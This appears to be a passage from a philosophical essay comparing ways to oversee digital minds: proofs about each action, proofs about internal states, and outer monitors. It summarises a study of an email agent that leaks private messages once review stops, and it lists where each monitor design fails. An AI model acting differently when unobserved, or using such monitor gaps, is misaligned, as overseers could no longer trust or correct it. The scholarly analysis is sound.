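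Bostrom and Shulman give an unusual reason for regulating thought. A powerful AI might be able to create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". A rule about outward actions wouldn't protect these victims. A different rule could prohibit running a simulation detailed enough to be a person, without prohibiting any opinion. This rule would also be hard to define, but it would restrict much less of the mind's thinking.

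### Helping to police oneself

An overseer can inspect a mind without its help, but may need its help to obtain a proof. Some minds might object more to helping than to being inspected. A political dissident might rather have the police read their letters than sign a declaration of loyalty, because signing would make them a participant. Others might prefer to answer one narrow question and keep their letters private. The objection applies only when the mind has to help, and sometimes a developer or a separate program can supply the proof instead.

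The overseer could let each mind choose between proof and inspection, but the choice might not mean much. Bradley and Saad point out that a developer could shape Emma until she agreed to being monitored. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent can be engineered, and that demand for unusually compliant workers could lead one such worker to copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. If a million copies of such a mind accepted a proof requirement, that would be little evidence that the requirement was fair.

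### Staying provable

A proof that a mind's whole program has some property may no longer apply after the mind learns something. The mind must then find a new proof, and it may not be able to. Suppose a mind reads a novel and comes to see loyalty differently. If it can't prove that its revised program complies, it has to give up either the new view or its permission to run, so a cautious mind might stop reading novels.

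Bradley and Saad hold that Emma's developer wrongs her by limiting her ability to improve herself and change her values, and by making her averse to reflecting on them. A proof requirement could unintentionally have a similar effect. Returning the mind to its last certified version would keep its compliance provable but erase what it had learned since.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved versions of a mind approve or veto later changes after observing their effects. This could protect a mind from manipulation, but it would also let the mind's past self overrule its present one. People often change their views in ways their younger selves would have rejected.

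A better solution is to apply the proof to a small component that every action must pass through, such as a program that compares each refund with a limit. The rest of the mind can then change freely, and the component needs a new proof only if someone changes it.

### Why only digital minds?

Nobody requires people to prove that they will never commit a crime. One explanation is that they can't, since nobody has a person's complete program. This would make the demand pointless for people, but it wouldn't justify imposing it on anyone else, including a digital mind.

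Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that minds that are easy to copy may need different rules about reproduction.

Suppose a faithful emulation of a woman's brain runs at human speed on a single computer and can't copy itself. It seems no more dangerous than she is, so it would be unfair to demand a proof from it and not from her. If it could run a thousand times faster or make a thousand copies of itself, the demand would be easier to justify. The requirement should therefore depend on what a mind can do, not on whether it is digital.

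*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too anthropomorphic, because it seems to adapt human rights to beings that may not fit them. A mind very unlike a person might care a great deal about who may run copies of it and not at all about privacy. The objection doesn't apply to brain emulations, which would have human concerns. For other minds, the overseer would have to find out what they value, and the answers might again reflect how their developers trained them.

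### Proved conduct and willing compliance

A mind that can't break a rule may seem less admirable than one that chooses to follow it. If the rule keeps someone's messages private, that person benefits equally either way, but the mind's motives may affect what it does in situations the rule doesn't cover.

Motives are hard to infer from behaviour. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, describe an email agent with a rule against disclosing private messages. The agent forwards none while someone reviews its traffic, but forwards some once the review stops. They argue that training based on scored behaviour can't distinguish this agent from one that always complies, because both get the same scores. Secret tests don't solve the problem, because scoring a test makes it one more observed situation.

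A property proof could distinguish the two agents because it covers every run in its stated range, whether or not anyone is watching, but it wouldn't show why the second agent complies.

Baum and colleagues argue that good dispositions would be the wrong goal even if someone could verify them. Trusting an agent's disposition gives it the final say when nobody is supervising. People have a claim to this discretion that artifacts lack "by default and without counter-evidence". They consider it safer to make violations unavailable through controls outside the trained system.

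If a digital mind has interests that count, that may be the counter-evidence Baum and colleagues allow for. Those interests would strengthen the mind's claim to discretion in general, but not necessarily its claim to every dangerous option. A bank can put a time lock on its vault without wronging an honest clerk. Baum and colleagues cite fiduciary law, which governs people who manage others' affairs. It sometimes removes an option that creates a conflict of interest instead of trying to judge motives.

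Baum and colleagues also discuss the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that it can be rational to keep agreements even when cheating would go unnoticed. His argument requires that others can judge people's dispositions better than chance and that they exclude cheats from future cooperation. Baum and colleagues think trained systems fail both conditions, because their dispositions are hidden and they have no lasting interests for exclusion to harm. Some digital minds might meet both, however. FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, has a readable disposition because other programs can examine its code and prove how it will act. A digital mind that disclosed its program might be readable in the same way, and one that cared about its future would lose something by being excluded.

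Baum and colleagues accept that some norms, such as those against manipulation and misleading framing, need case-by-case interpretation and may require something like a good disposition. Willing compliance is therefore most valuable where no predicate adequately captures the norm. An overseer should avoid damaging it with unnecessary demands, since control has been found to make people less willing to cooperate. The overseer could also leave the mind able to break some low-stakes rules, so that it has a chance to show it would follow them anyway.

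### Three designs compared

An overseer could require a digital mind to provide a proof about each action or about its internal states, or could use an external monitor that works without one.

| | Proof about each action | Proof about internal states | Outer monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer learns | That the action complies | A fact about what the mind thinks or could think | The actions it checks |
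| What the mind must do | Help supply a proof before acting | Help supply evidence about its own thinking | Nothing |
| Thoughts it prohibits | None | Any that the predicate excludes | None |
| Effect of learning something new | None, if the predicate covers only the action | A property proof may need replacing | None |
| Main gap | Harm inside the mind or outside the predicate | Harm outside the predicate | Harm inside the mind, or actions it can't recognize as harmful |

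The proof in the first column concerns one action at a time. A property proof that the mind will never take a forbidden action is more burdensome, because almost any change in the mind's thinking could affect its actions. Requiring this proof doesn't prohibit any particular thought, but the mind has to keep thinking in ways that allow the property to be proved.

The outer monitor interferes least with thought, even though it requires the least trust in the mind. It can still intrude on the mind's dealings with others. To enforce a refund limit, a monitor needs the amount of each payment, and it might also record the customer's name. With a zero-knowledge proof for each action, the payment system could check that a refund was at most $100 without revealing the exact amount to the overseer. This privacy would require more work from the mind.

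For most rules about actions, the overseer should therefore start with a monitor and offer action proofs to minds that want more privacy. Proofs about internal states are much harder to justify. The best case for them is mind crime, where the harm happens inside the mind and no outer monitor could stop it. Even then, the predicate should describe the harm to the victims, not the mind's opinions.
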